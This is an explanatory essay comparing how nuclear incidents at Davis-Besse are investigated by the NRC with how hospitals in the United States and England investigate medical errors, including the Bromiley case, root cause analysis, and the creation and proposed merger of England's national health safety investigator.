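The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, writes the rules, inspects plants and fines their owners. It also investigates why things go wrong. Congress separated the NTSB from the transport regulators in 1974, but proposals to separate nuclear investigations from the NRC in the same way have failed.

Three failures at Davis-Besse, a one-reactor plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, have tested this arrangement. A valve stuck open in 1977, the plant lost all its feedwater in 1985, and workers found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002. None of these events damaged the core, but a similar valve failure contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

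### 1977 and Three Mile Island

Davis-Besse has a pressurized water reactor, built by Babcock & Wilcox. Water under high pressure carries heat from the core to two steam generators. There the heat boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, and the steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, maintains the pressure around the core. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve on the tank opens.

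In September 1977 that valve stuck open while the reactor was at 9% power. As steam escaped and the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil and pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The operators saw the level rising and cut back the emergency pumps, although the reactor was losing water. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve behind it, and the plant was not seriously damaged.

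Some engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood the danger. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, Joe Kelly suggested in November 1977 that the company tell its customers about it. A colleague in the department responsible for operator training replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who headed the work on emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo, but the utilities still got no warning.

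On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which was running at nearly full power. The operators misread the pressurizer in the same way and cut back the pumps. No one closed the second valve for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* noted that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated the Davis-Besse incident, but neither had told utilities what operators should do. The report found that the companies had failed to gather enough information about safety problems, analyze it or act on it, and that the NRC had a similar problem. United Airlines had made much the same mistake in 1974,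 when it warned only its own pilots about the approach to Dulles.

The Kemeny Commission's *Commission Recommendations* proposed abolishing the NRC's five-member leadership and restructuring the agency. The NRC kept its five-member leadership, but in 1980 it created an office to look for patterns in plants' operating experience, which the commission had also recommended.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It evaluates members' plants and shares the lessons from one plant's problems with the others, a channel the industry lacked in 1977. According to *An Independent Safety Organization* (Kato, Weinstock and colleagues, 1985), INPO was screening about 10,000 reports a year by the mid-1980s. From these it produced 80–100 short accounts of significant events and 10–15 longer reports with recommendations. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential,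 which probably makes plant staff more candid but prevents outsiders from checking its work.

### The proposal for a nuclear safety board

In November 1977, Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, suggested a nuclear counterpart to the NTSB. After Three Mile Island, a special inquiry for the NRC led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin proposed a board with a much larger role, including checks on the NRC's licensing. A House committee approved a narrower version in 1980, but Congress never enacted it. In 1984 Congress asked the NRC to study the idea, and the NRC assigned the study to Brookhaven National Laboratory.

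Because it had little time, the Brookhaven team (Kato and colleagues) relied heavily on the opinions of the more than 40 people it interviewed. It judged the NRC's investigations generally competent and found no case of bias. But it saw a potential conflict of interest, since the NRC's own actions or omissions might have contributed to an event. Plant staff also tended to see the investigators as adversaries because the investigators came from the NRC's regulatory and enforcement staff. The NRC, INPO, the plant's owner and the equipment makers often ran overlapping investigations that interfered with each other.

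The team wanted to copy four features of the NTSB's work: a single investigation led by people independent of the regulator, a focus on facts and causes, the party system, and public recommendations that the regulator must answer. It also saw that nuclear plants would need some different procedures. Investigators can leave a wrecked airplane alone for weeks, but a reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so operators may have to repair equipment that investigators want to preserve.

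Kato and colleagues nevertheless advised against a separate board for the time being. They expected no more than about 12 events a year to need a full field investigation, and thought an agency with fewer than 125 employees would be too small to be viable. They proposed an Office of Nuclear Safety inside the NRC, with a staff of about 80. It would be separate from licensing and enforcement and report directly to the commissioners. Their argument about size is reasonable, but it applies only to a board devoted to nuclear power, and Congress could have given the work to an existing investigative agency.

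The NRC did not adopt the proposal as Brookhaven made it. According to a summary in the NRC's document index, one reviewer commented that a new organization would improve the public's view of the agency but not necessarily its performance. The commissioners discussed the study on May 9, 1985, and the chairman, Nunzio Palladino, asked for a paper by the end of the month on the problems it had identified. The staff proposed an incident investigation program that would use temporary teams instead of a permanent office, and they soon had a chance to try it at Davis-Besse.

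### The loss of feedwater in 1985

On June 9, 1985, the plant was running at 90% power when one of its two main feedwater pumps failed and the reactor shut down automatically. A false signal then closed the valves that supplied steam to the other main pump. An operator tried to start the auxiliary feedwater system but pushed the wrong buttons, which cut it off from both steam generators. The auxiliary pumps then ran too fast and shut down, and valves that should have reopened stayed shut.

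With no feedwater, the steam generators boiled dry and could no longer take heat from the core. The pressure rose, and the relief valve on the pressurizer opened three times. The third time it was slow to close, according to the NRC's *Issue 125*, and the pressure fell rapidly. This was the same kind of failure as in 1977. Operators had to leave the control room to restore the feedwater by hand.

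There had been earlier warning signs at the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), a group critical of the NRC, pointed out that a new pressure instrument had already caused two false signals like the one on June 9. It argued that the event would not have happened if the owner had corrected the fault instead of tolerating it. The NRC's *Precursor Description and Analysis* records that the plant had also lost its main feedwater and one auxiliary pump during a test in January 1985.

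The NRC's most senior staff official, the Executive Director for Operations, sent a team under the proposed program. In its July report, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), the team looked beyond the operator's error and traced the event mainly to the owner's inattention to the care of its equipment. The owner, Toledo Edison, did a root cause analysis, a type of structured internal review that hospitals also use. Its *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event* reached a partly similar view. It said the operator had pressed the wrong buttons, and that design flaws, failed equipment and human factors problems had made the error worse.

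The NRC shared what it learned much faster than in 1977. While the team was still working, the agency issued *Information Notice No. 85-50* (1985) to tell other plants what had happened. On August 5 it sent the full report to every reactor owner. The team's leader, Rossi, noted in *Transmittal of the Transcripts Concerning the June 9, 1985 Loss of Feedwater* (1985) that the interview transcripts and background documents were in the NRC's public reading room, much as they would be in an NTSB docket.

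The NRC made such teams a permanent part of its work. The rules for them are in Management Directive 8.3, which the agency revised in May 2023 (NRC, 2023).

| | NTSB | NRC incident investigation team |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | A separate agency | NRC staff with no significant earlier role in licensing or inspecting the plant, as far as possible |
| Who oversees the work | The Board | The Executive Director for Operations |
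| Cause | Probable cause and contributing factors | Probable and contributing causes |
| Rule violations | No power to enforce rules | The team does not assess specific violations; other NRC staff do |
| Companies' role | Parties join the fact-finding | The owner supplies information and comments on the final report |
| Usual time | 12–24 months | 45 days |
| Follow-up | Recommendations that others may refuse | Actions that the NRC assigns to its own offices |

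The team's leader decides which equipment the owner must leave untouched, much as the NTSB controls wreckage, but must allow any maintenance that safety requires. The biggest omission from the NTSB's method is the party system, so no rival company or union is there to challenge the owner's engineers.

The NRC's *Management Directive 8.9, "Accident Investigation,"* also lets the agency set up an Accident Review Group for an event of extraordinary safety significance. The group reports directly to the commissioners, which is closer to the independence that Brookhaven wanted, but it is temporary and only for rare cases.

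### Risk as a trigger

The NTSB looks first at the harm done, such as deaths or major damage. The most important events in nuclear power may harm nobody, so the NRC also estimates how close the plant came to an accident.

The measure is conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance that an event, once it had happened, would have gone on to damage the core, given which equipment was actually working. Suppose a reactor shuts down and has two cooling systems left, either of which is enough to cool the core. One fails once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in 100. If the failures are independent, the CCDP is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. Analysts use a computer model of the plant to add up the probabilities of many such sequences.

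The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) links the estimate to three kinds of response. A special inspection is the smallest, an augmented inspection team is larger, and an incident investigation team is the most formal. The ranges of estimates for these responses overlap so that managers can consider uncertainty and other features of the event.

| CCDP | Response |
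|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | No additional inspection |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | No additional inspection, or a special inspection |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Special inspection or augmented team |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Augmented team or incident investigation team |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Incident investigation team |

The NRC can also send a team without relying on the number, for example after a serious emergency declaration or a poorly understood event. Teams sent at higher levels of response are more independent. Special and augmented inspection teams report to the regional or headquarters managers who send them, and may include people who have inspected the same plant before.

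On July 8, 2021, during a test at full power, a circuit breaker at Davis-Besse failed and cut one of the plant's power supplies. An automatic switch should have connected the generator's voltage regulator to a second supply, but the switch itself ran on the supply that had just failed. Its only backup, an aged battery, did not work. The reactor shut down, and a steam valve that had lost power stayed open, which overcooled the reactor. Operators started the emergency cooling pumps and sent someone to close the valve by hand.

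The NRC initially estimated the CCDP at 1 in 1,000,000, the lowest value at which the table allows a special inspection. It sent six people, who also examined several failures of the plant's emergency diesel generators. A later analysis put the CCDP at 3 in 1,000,000 (Hunter, 2022, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program 2021 Annual Report*), which was still in the same range.

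The NRC calculates risk slightly differently when equipment is broken but no event occurs. For nine days in 2020, one of the plant's two main emergency generators could not have started. The NRC (2021) estimated that this raised the chance of core damage over those days by 1.9 in a million, from 1.7 to 3.6. The same fault lasting a full year would have added about 77 in a million, and the increase was about 2.5% of that because nine days is about 2.5% of a year. The risk from fires accounted for 1.6 of the 1.9, and the NRC calculated that part with the plant owner's model. Its analyst did not know whether the model substantially overstated the risk. These figures are estimates rather than measurements, but they are useful for ranking problems.

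The trigger also works only if someone calculates the CCDP. In August 2021, Hurricane Ida cut the Waterford plant in Louisiana off from the power grid. Hunter later put the CCDP at 1 in 2,000, high enough for an augmented team or an incident investigation team, but the NRC had made no estimate under the directive. The NRC found no fault in the owner's performance, so it had nothing to penalize, but under its own rules the CCDP should reflect the loss of safety margin regardless of who was at fault.

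### Event reports and corrective action

Most events at nuclear plants never lead to a team investigation. Owners must send the NRC a licensee event report, generally within 60 days, after certain events, such as the automatic start of a safety system. Unlike pilots' reports to NASA, these reports are compulsory and name the plant. Energy Harbor's *Reactor Trip due to Failed Uninterruptible Power Supply and Steam Feedwater Rupture* (2021) describes the sequence, failed parts and causes of the July 2021 shutdown in seven pages. The company, which owned the plant at the time, acknowledged that its engineers had apparently not considered how a failure of the backup power unit would affect the switch.

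Owners must file event reports, so these come closer to a true count than voluntary reports do, but they still miss some problems. The NRC received 135 in 2021, compared with about 2,200 a year in the mid-1980s. Plants have become more reliable, but the NRC has also narrowed what owners must report. Analysts examined 31 of the 135 in detail and identified four events or faults in 2021 that had raised the risk enough to count as "precursors" of an accident. Three of the four were at Davis-Besse. The owner had not filed an event report for one of those three, a faulty switch that left a diesel generator unavailable for 99 days.

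Smaller problems go into the plant's own corrective action program. Workers record anything from a leaking pipe to a confusing procedure, and managers rank the problems, look for causes and track the repairs. NRC rules require owners to find and correct conditions that affect safety, and inspectors review each plant's program every two years. They completed a review at Davis-Besse in May 2025, according to the NRC's *Biennial Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Report* (2025).

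This is a sensible division of labor, since no federal agency could investigate every leaking pipe. But it relies on the owner to recognize when small problems have a common cause.

### The cavity in the reactor lid

Davis-Besse's corrective action program failed badly in the years before 2002. The water around the core contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. This water was leaking through cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. Rust was clogging the filters of radiation monitors inside the containment building, and workers had to change the filters every day or two. They treated the filters as the problem and did not find the source of the rust.

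In 2001 inspections at another plant found cracks running around its nozzles, which could eventually have caused a nozzle to break off. The NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which then owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a planned refueling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but accepted a compromise that let it run until February 16, 2002.

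During repairs in March, one of the leaking nozzles came loose. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel beside it. Only the vessel's thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the increase in the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000. That figure also covers two other problems: debris could have clogged the sump that supplies water after a leak, and the high-pressure emergency pumps might have failed. The Public Interest Network's *Unacceptable Risk* (2012) called Davis-Besse perhaps the most dangerous US nuclear incident since Three Mile Island. The network opposes nuclear power, but the NRC's figure makes its description plausible. By the network's count, the NRC had rated only four reactor events since 1990 as riskier than 1 in 1,000.

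A risk that high would call for an incident investigation team under the current table. The NRC sent an augmented team, then set up a separate lessons-learned task force to examine its own part in the event as well as the owner's. In September 2002, the task force concluded that the damage had been preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on earlier experience with leaks and corrosion. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted 49.

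Outsiders were much harsher about the decision to let the plant keep running. The NRC's inspector general, whose office is independent of the agency's management, concluded in December 2002 that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected that conclusion. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no specific guidance for such a decision and had underestimated the risk, though even its estimate was higher than it normally accepted. The auditors also criticized the NRC for having no plans to improve how it decides whether to shut down a plant.

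Incomplete and misleading information partly excuses the staff's decision, but it does not explain why they accepted a risk above their own limit. They were weighing the risk of cracked nozzles, and nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity. FirstEnergy had also given them misleading information about its earlier inspections of the lid. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

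### Should the regulator investigate?

The main advantage of the NRC's arrangement is that investigators work for an agency that can act on what they find. After an event, the NRC can get the owner to commit to keeping the reactor shut until the agency agrees to a restart. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years after the discovery of the cavity. The NTSB, by contrast, spent 50 years asking for automatic train braking. The NRC also has its own reactor specialists and an inspector stationed at each plant, so it doesn't rely only on the owner's engineers for information about the plant.

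The disadvantage is clearest when an investigation has to examine the NRC's own decision. Under the directive, an incident investigation team must consider whether the NRC's earlier actions were adequate, and the inspector general can send observers. Yet the team reports to the Executive Director for Operations, who also supervises the staff whose decisions it may criticize. In *The NRC Puts Safety Second* (The Scientist, 1987), the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the agency's "primary and instinctive allegiance" was to the industry. One bad decision in 2001 does not prove so broad a claim, but the most critical accounts of that decision came from an inspector general and an auditor, not from the NRC's investigators.

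Brookhaven's proposed office would have helped with this, because its staff would have reported directly to the commissioners and could have examined the 2001 decision without answering to the managers responsible for it. If the commissioners themselves had been at fault, a separate board would have been better. With either arrangement, the NRC could have kept its power to order repairs, just as the FAA kept its powers when the NTSB became independent.

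The commissioners' independence has become less certain. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and revise its reactor oversight to reduce unnecessary burdens. The next month he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, before his term ended. An office reporting to the commissioners, as Brookhaven proposed, would now face the same risk to its independence as the NTSB does after the firings of Board members.

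## Hospital investigations in the United States and England

On March 29, 2005, Elaine Bromiley, aged 37, went into a private clinic in England for a routine sinus operation. She went under anesthesia at 8:35 a.m. and problems began almost immediately, according to *Accidents will happen* (2016), an article from MDDUS, a British organization that defends doctors in legal disputes. Her brain went without enough oxygen for about 20 minutes. She died on April 11, after her husband agreed to end life support.

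Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot, assumed an investigation would follow. "You get an independent team in. You investigate. You learn," he told the New Statesman. He said he learned that this would not normally happen unless he sued or complained. At his request, the clinic commissioned a review by Michael Harmer, a professor of anesthesia, on the condition that it would not assign blame.

### What the review of Elaine Bromiley's death found

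The anesthetist could not insert a laryngeal mask, a device that sits over the top of the windpipe and delivers oxygen. The patient's blood oxygen level fell to 40% (a healthy level is above 95%). A second senior anesthetist and the surgeon joined in, and all three kept trying to pass a breathing tube down her throat.

Anesthetists call this emergency "can't intubate, can't ventilate". Under their guidelines, they should stop trying to place the tube and get oxygen into the patient another way, if necessary through a cut in the front of the neck. Harmer (2005), in *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley*, found that the doctors had spent too long on the tube. They had the skills to make the cut, and the staff had put the equipment in the room. He wrote that "the clinicians appeared to become oblivious to the passing of time". He also criticized their decision to send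 her to an ordinary recovery room instead of intensive care. He could not say for certain that she would have lived if they had acted differently.

Some of the most important evidence came out later, at the inquest. Harmer had been unable to interview the surgeon, so Martin Bromiley combined the review with the inquest evidence in a corrected timeline. It shows that one nurse announced that the kit for opening the windpipe was ready, and the doctors ignored her. Another nurse arranged an intensive care bed, then cancelled it because of how the doctors reacted. MDDUS reported that the doctors considered both steps over-reactions.

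Airlines had already faced this problem. In 1978 a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel in Portland, Oregon, while the captain worried about the landing gear, even though the other crew members knew the fuel was low. The NTSB recommended training captains to listen and junior crew to be more assertive, and airlines later taught this widely. Harmer likewise suggested that any staff member should feel comfortable proposing a treatment, and that someone should call out the elapsed time in an emergency.

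Martin Bromiley published the review so that others could learn from it. In 2007 he set up a campaign group of clinicians, managers and safety experts with support from a charity, according to the Health Foundation's *Clinical Human Factors Group*. *How mistakes can save lives* (Leslie, 2014) describes his ambition as changing how British medicine is practiced. The review was good, but it happened only because Bromiley, a widower who knew about accident investigation, asked for it, and no other hospital had to read it.

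### How an American hospital investigates itself

American hospitals mostly investigate their own errors. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most of them, has required a root cause analysis after a "sentinel event", which is broadly a death or a severe or permanent injury that the patient's illness does not explain. The hospital has 45 business days to finish the analysis and a plan of action. It doesn't have to report the event to the Commission, which therefore has no complete count of such events.

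The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) developed a more detailed procedure for its hospitals around 2000. Staff score each event by how severe it was, or could plausibly have been, and by how often such events happen. The VA also tried a near-miss system run by NASA.

| Severity | Frequent | Occasional | Uncommon | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Major | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
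| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A score of 3 generally requires a root cause analysis, even if the patient was unharmed. The score is much cruder than the NRC's estimate of the chance of core damage, but it also identifies events that were nearly disasters. Crimes and deliberately unsafe acts go to a separate process that can lead to discipline.

The hospital then appoints a small team from different professions. The team interviews the people involved in the event, but they do not join it. Its members build a timeline, compare it with what should have happened, and keep asking why until they reach something the hospital can change. They write each cause as a chain from a condition to an error to an outcome, and they are not allowed to stop at "the nurse made a mistake". For each action they propose, they name someone responsible and a way to measure whether it worked.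 The hospital's director must accept or reject each one.

In an invented example, a nurse in a newborn unit flushes a baby's intravenous line with heparin, a drug that prevents clots. The vial should contain 10 units per milliliter, but it contains 10,000. The baby bleeds, doctors reverse the drug's effect, and the baby recovers.

The timeline starts that morning in the pharmacy, where a technician filled the unit's drug cabinet. The team's questions might run as follows:

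- Why did the baby get the wrong dose? The nurse took a vial from the right drawer and did not read its label closely.
- Why was the wrong vial in the drawer? The technician had put it there.
- Why did the technician choose it? The two strengths came in similar vials with similar labels, and the pharmacy kept them side by side.
- Why did nobody catch the mistake? The pharmacist who should have checked the tray was working alone, and the cabinet did not scan barcodes.
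- Why did the pharmacy send vials at all? The unit had never switched to syringes that arrive filled with the weak solution.

The team could propose a fix at any of these points. The VA ranks fixes by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing.

| Strength | Kind of action | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Remind nurses to read the label; have a second person check the tray |
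| Intermediate | Checklists, better software, more staff, removing look-alike products | Buy the two strengths from different makers, so the vials look different |
| Stronger | Physical changes, simpler processes, equipment that blocks the error | Stop stocking the strong solution anywhere near the unit; fit a cabinet that rejects the wrong barcode |

Boeing's redesigned door plug would rank as a stronger action.

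In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, published a revision of the method called RCA², for "root cause analysis and actions". Its main aim was to make reviews lead to action, and the foundation wanted each one to produce at least one intermediate or stronger action. It also wanted teams of four to six people to start within 72 hours and finish in 30–45 days, and it recommended including a patient representative with no connection to the case. The revision did not give teams authority over the hospital's budget, so managers can still choose the reminder over the new cabinet.

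### What the reviews achieve

Hospital investigations rarely recommend strong actions. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert and colleagues, 2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 reviews in the Australian state of Victoria and rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a 2023 review of research on local investigations, found that fewer than 7% of recommendations could count as strong or aimed at the system. It attributes this partly to investigators' lack of training and expertise, and partly to the method, which can lead teams to focus on individuals. The pattern appears in many countries, so the culture of a single health system can't explain it.

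The ranking rests more on engineering judgment than on trials in hospitals, and a drill, which it rates as weak, may help a well-rehearsed team more than a badly designed machine would. Harmer's suggestions about speaking up and timekeeping wouldn't count as strong actions, but they address what went wrong in that operating room. Still, a hospital that responds to nearly every injury with more training is relying on the same defense that failed to prevent the injury.

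Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 reviews from eight years at one American academic hospital. Training was the most common type of solution, at 20%, followed closely by changing a process and then by reinforcing an existing policy. The same kinds of event kept happening, including some that teams had already analyzed several times. This suggests the reviews were not working well, though the study covers only one hospital and nobody knows how often the events would have recurred without the reviews.

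The record on follow-through is better. Mills, Neily and colleagues (2005) studied 176 reviews of patient falls at 100 VA facilities. By the facilities' own accounts, they had fully carried out about three-fifths of the planned actions and partly carried out another fifth, and more than a third of the facilities had fewer serious injuries from falls. Falls are unusually easy to study, however, because they happen often enough to count.

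Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies of root cause analysis and found only two that showed, to some extent, that it had made patients safer. This is weak support for a procedure that hospitals have used for more than 20 years, but it doesn't prove that the procedure fails. Most of the studies didn't measure harm to patients, and a hospital that leaves a sponge inside a patient once every few years can't easily show that the rate has fallen.

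### Criticisms of root cause analysis

Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost (2008) argued in the medical journal JAMA that hospitals had adopted the method without good evidence that it worked. Teams did the analysis with varying skill, and often nobody checked afterward whether the risk had fallen. Each hospital also worked alone on problems it shared with thousands of others.

Heparin overdoses illustrate that last point. In September 2006, three babies died at Methodist Hospital in Indianapolis after staff gave them a heparin solution 1,000 times too strong, through much the same mix-up as in the invented case. The deaths were national news, but even a perfect analysis at Methodist could not have changed the stock in another hospital's pharmacy. Fourteen months later, staff at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles made the same mistake with three more patients, including the actor Dennis Quaid's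 newborn twins, who survived.

Peerally, Carr and colleagues criticized the method more broadly in *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017). They argued that the name encourages a search for a single cause, which is also Leveson's complaint about the NTSB's probable cause. A timeline can turn into a simple story that leaves out how the organization works. Hospital investigators are often part-timers with little training in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other. They may also have to report on their own managers, who can influence the report. Many problems have no single owner because the manufacturer, the regulator and the hospital each control only part of the solution.

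Defenders of the method can fairly reply that much of this describes root cause analysis done badly. The VA's procedure already forbids teams to stop at human error and usually produces more than one cause, and RCA² was an attempt to fix the weak corrective actions. Peerally and colleagues wanted hospitals to keep investigating, but with trained investigators, more use of human factors expertise, and analysis across many incidents. The reply is weaker against the complaints about independence and reach, because a better-trained team still works for the hospital and can't redesign a manufacturer's vial.

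In 2022 England's National Health Service (NHS) replaced a framework that had relied on root cause analysis with one that lets hospitals choose among several methods and do fewer but better investigations. By then England also had a national investigator.

### England's national investigator

The UK government modeled the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which began work in 2017, on accident investigators in other industries. It set up the branch to investigate up to 30 serious incidents a year, according to *Gov response to the Report of the JC HSSI Bill*, the government's reply to the parliamentary committee that examined a bill to make HSIB independent.

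HSIB chose cases by how much harm they had done, how far the risk extended across the health service, and how much others could learn from them. One early case concerned a three-year-old who died after swallowing a coin-shaped battery that doctors did not detect. A hospital could teach its doctors to recognize the symptoms, but it had no say over how companies designed and packaged the batteries. In a 2019 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Health Service Safety Investigations Bill [HL]*, a minister similarly argued that a local hospital would probably have lacked the skill or reach to find out what had happened outside the hospital.

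The minister also conceded that HSIB lacked independence and the powers it needed. It was part of an NHS organization and could not force anyone to cooperate. Parliament passed a law in 2022 to change this, and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced HSIB on October 1, 2023. HSSIB is separate from the NHS, though the health department sponsors it. Its investigators can enter premises and demand documents, and people have to cooperate, according to HSSIB's *HSIB legacy*. The health secretary can ask it to investigate. HSSIB's representative told MPs in June 2026 that it would be worrying if anyone could stop it from investigating, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*.

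HSSIB makes recommendations to national bodies as well as hospitals. Recipients must reply in writing by a deadline but may reject the recommendations. Much the same rules apply to the Transportation Department when it receives recommendations from the NTSB.

It is unclear whether these investigations have made patients safer. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Services Safety Investigations Body Impact Assessment* (2022) estimated the new body's net value to society at minus £51.6 million. The negative result is probably not very informative, because the injuries an investigator prevents are harder to measure than its spending on salaries and offices.

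### "Safe space"

The 2022 law protects what people tell HSSIB, an arrangement known as "safe space". HSSIB publishes its findings, but it generally may not disclose statements and other material gathered during an investigation, and unauthorized disclosure can be a crime. The High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations. The reports are generally not admissible in lawsuits or disciplinary cases without the court's permission.

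HSSIB keeps much of the raw evidence secret, whereas the NTSB puts the facts in a public docket, where lawyers can use them. Secrecy makes sense in medicine, where a doctor's own account may be almost the only record of what happened. But it also means that outsiders can't check HSSIB's conclusions against the evidence, as they can with an NTSB docket.

Doctors' organizations largely welcomed the idea of safe space. According to the UK government's *Health and Care Bill* (2022), the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors and can remove them from the medical register, said in 2019 that safe space was consistent with doctors' duty to learn from mistakes.

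The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which investigates patients' complaints, did not want to lose access to evidence. Its briefing for the House of Lords, *Health and Care Bill* (2022), supported the new investigator but expressed "grave concerns" that the restriction would stop PHSO from getting justice for patients whom the NHS had failed. PHSO pointed out that it already investigates in private and has its own limits on disclosure. Patients' advocates also objected that relatives might never learn everything investigators knew about a death in their own family. A report about national lessons may not answer a family's questions about that death.

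It was harder to decide whether coroners, who hold inquests into unexplained deaths, should have access to protected material. The bill would have allowed it. Critics in the Lords argued that no doctor could then speak freely, because a coroner might have to disclose the statement in public, as Parallel Parliament's *Health and Care Bill* records. The government gave way, and in March 2022 Whitford (2022), in *Health and Care Bill, Lords Amendments, 30th March 2022*, thanked ministers for accepting the change. The Bromiley case shows a possible drawback of the decision, since the inquest brought out the evidence that Harmer's no-blame review had lacked. Under safe space, however, a coroner can still question witnesses directly.

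The government had earlier considered letting hospitals use safe space in their own investigations but decided against it, according to HSJ's *Government drops proposal for secret trust investigations*. The decision seems right, because a hospital investigating itself, unlike an independent body, has a reason to hide the hospital's mistakes.

### The plan to move HSSIB into the regulator

HSSIB was less than two years old when the government proposed to abolish it. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, had asked Penny Dash, a doctor and health service executive, to review six organizations involved in patient safety. In her July 2025 report, she found that too many bodies carried out reviews and that they produced an overwhelming number of recommendations. One of her nine proposals was to make HSSIB a distinct branch of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), according to Healthcare Management's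 *Streeting promises to 'streamline patient safety landscape'*. The CQC inspects hospitals and care homes and can prosecute them.

The government accepted the proposal and put it in a bill. The UK government's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet from May of that year, argued that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator, and that inspectors and investigators could learn from each other. It promised to keep safe space, with a ban on passing protected material to the CQC's other staff. Investigators would work inside the regulator, as they do at the NRC, and the argument for this is much the same.

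The plan had a weakness that the nuclear version lacks, because a regulator gains little from housing investigators who may not tell its inspectors what they know. The CQC warned in a letter that its investigators would hold information about risks to patients that the rest of the organization could not act on, and that it had not yet found a way to resolve this conflict completely, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*. HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court* reported that the CQC also feared having to argue against itself in the High Court. Presumably one part of the CQC would have been seeking evidence that another part had to protect.

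In July 2026, MPs raised the opposite worry, that staff might not believe their statements would stay inside the investigation branch, whatever the law said, because the CQC has a legal duty to act on what it learns (Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*). NASA's reporting system exists because pilots had the same doubt about the FAA. The CQC was also poorly prepared to take on sensitive new work. Streeting told Parliament that it had been "letting people down", and the government had promised to delay the transfer until the CQC improved (UK Parliament's *Report on patient safety across the Health and Care landscape in England*, 2025). One amendment would have set up a separate committee to oversee the investigators inside the CQC (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*).

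In October 2026 the government dropped the plan while the bill was in the House of Lords, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported. The bill was still in the Lords in mid-November, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026). Dash's complaint about too many recommendations was reasonable and remains unanswered. A hospital that receives hundreds of them from a dozen bodies has to ignore some, and keeping HSSIB independent does not help it choose which.

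### The campaign for an American board

The United States has no equivalent of HSSIB. Campaigners have proposed a National Patient Safety Board modeled on the NTSB, and Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, introduced a bill for one in 2022. The bill would have made the board an independent federal agency, according to the Jewish Healthcare Foundation's *House Bill Establishes Federal Agency Dedicated to Patient Safety*.

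That bill failed, and Barragán and Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican and a doctor, introduced a more modest version in March 2024. They placed the board inside the Department of Health and Human Services and described it as a public-private research and development team, according to the Jewish Healthcare Foundation's *Bipartisan Legislation Makes Patient Safety A National Priority*. The board would watch for warning signs in health data, partly with AI, study the causes of errors and propose solutions. It would not punish anyone, and the bill barred the use of its work in civil cases, according to AGORA's *National Patient Safety Board Act of 2024* (2024).

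The American Society of Anesthesiologists endorsed the bill (ASA, 2024). A group representing large employers, which pay for much of the country's health care, also endorsed it in a press release from the Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán.

People who want an NTSB for medicine could object that this board would have lacked the NTSB's independence. The department that would house it also runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, and sets safety conditions for the hospitals it pays. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid that kind of conflict. People who doubt that a new board is needed can point out that the country already has several patient safety programs, including a federal research agency and a network of organizations that collect hospitals' confidential reports. Another body that could only study and recommend might repeat the problem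 Dash described in England.

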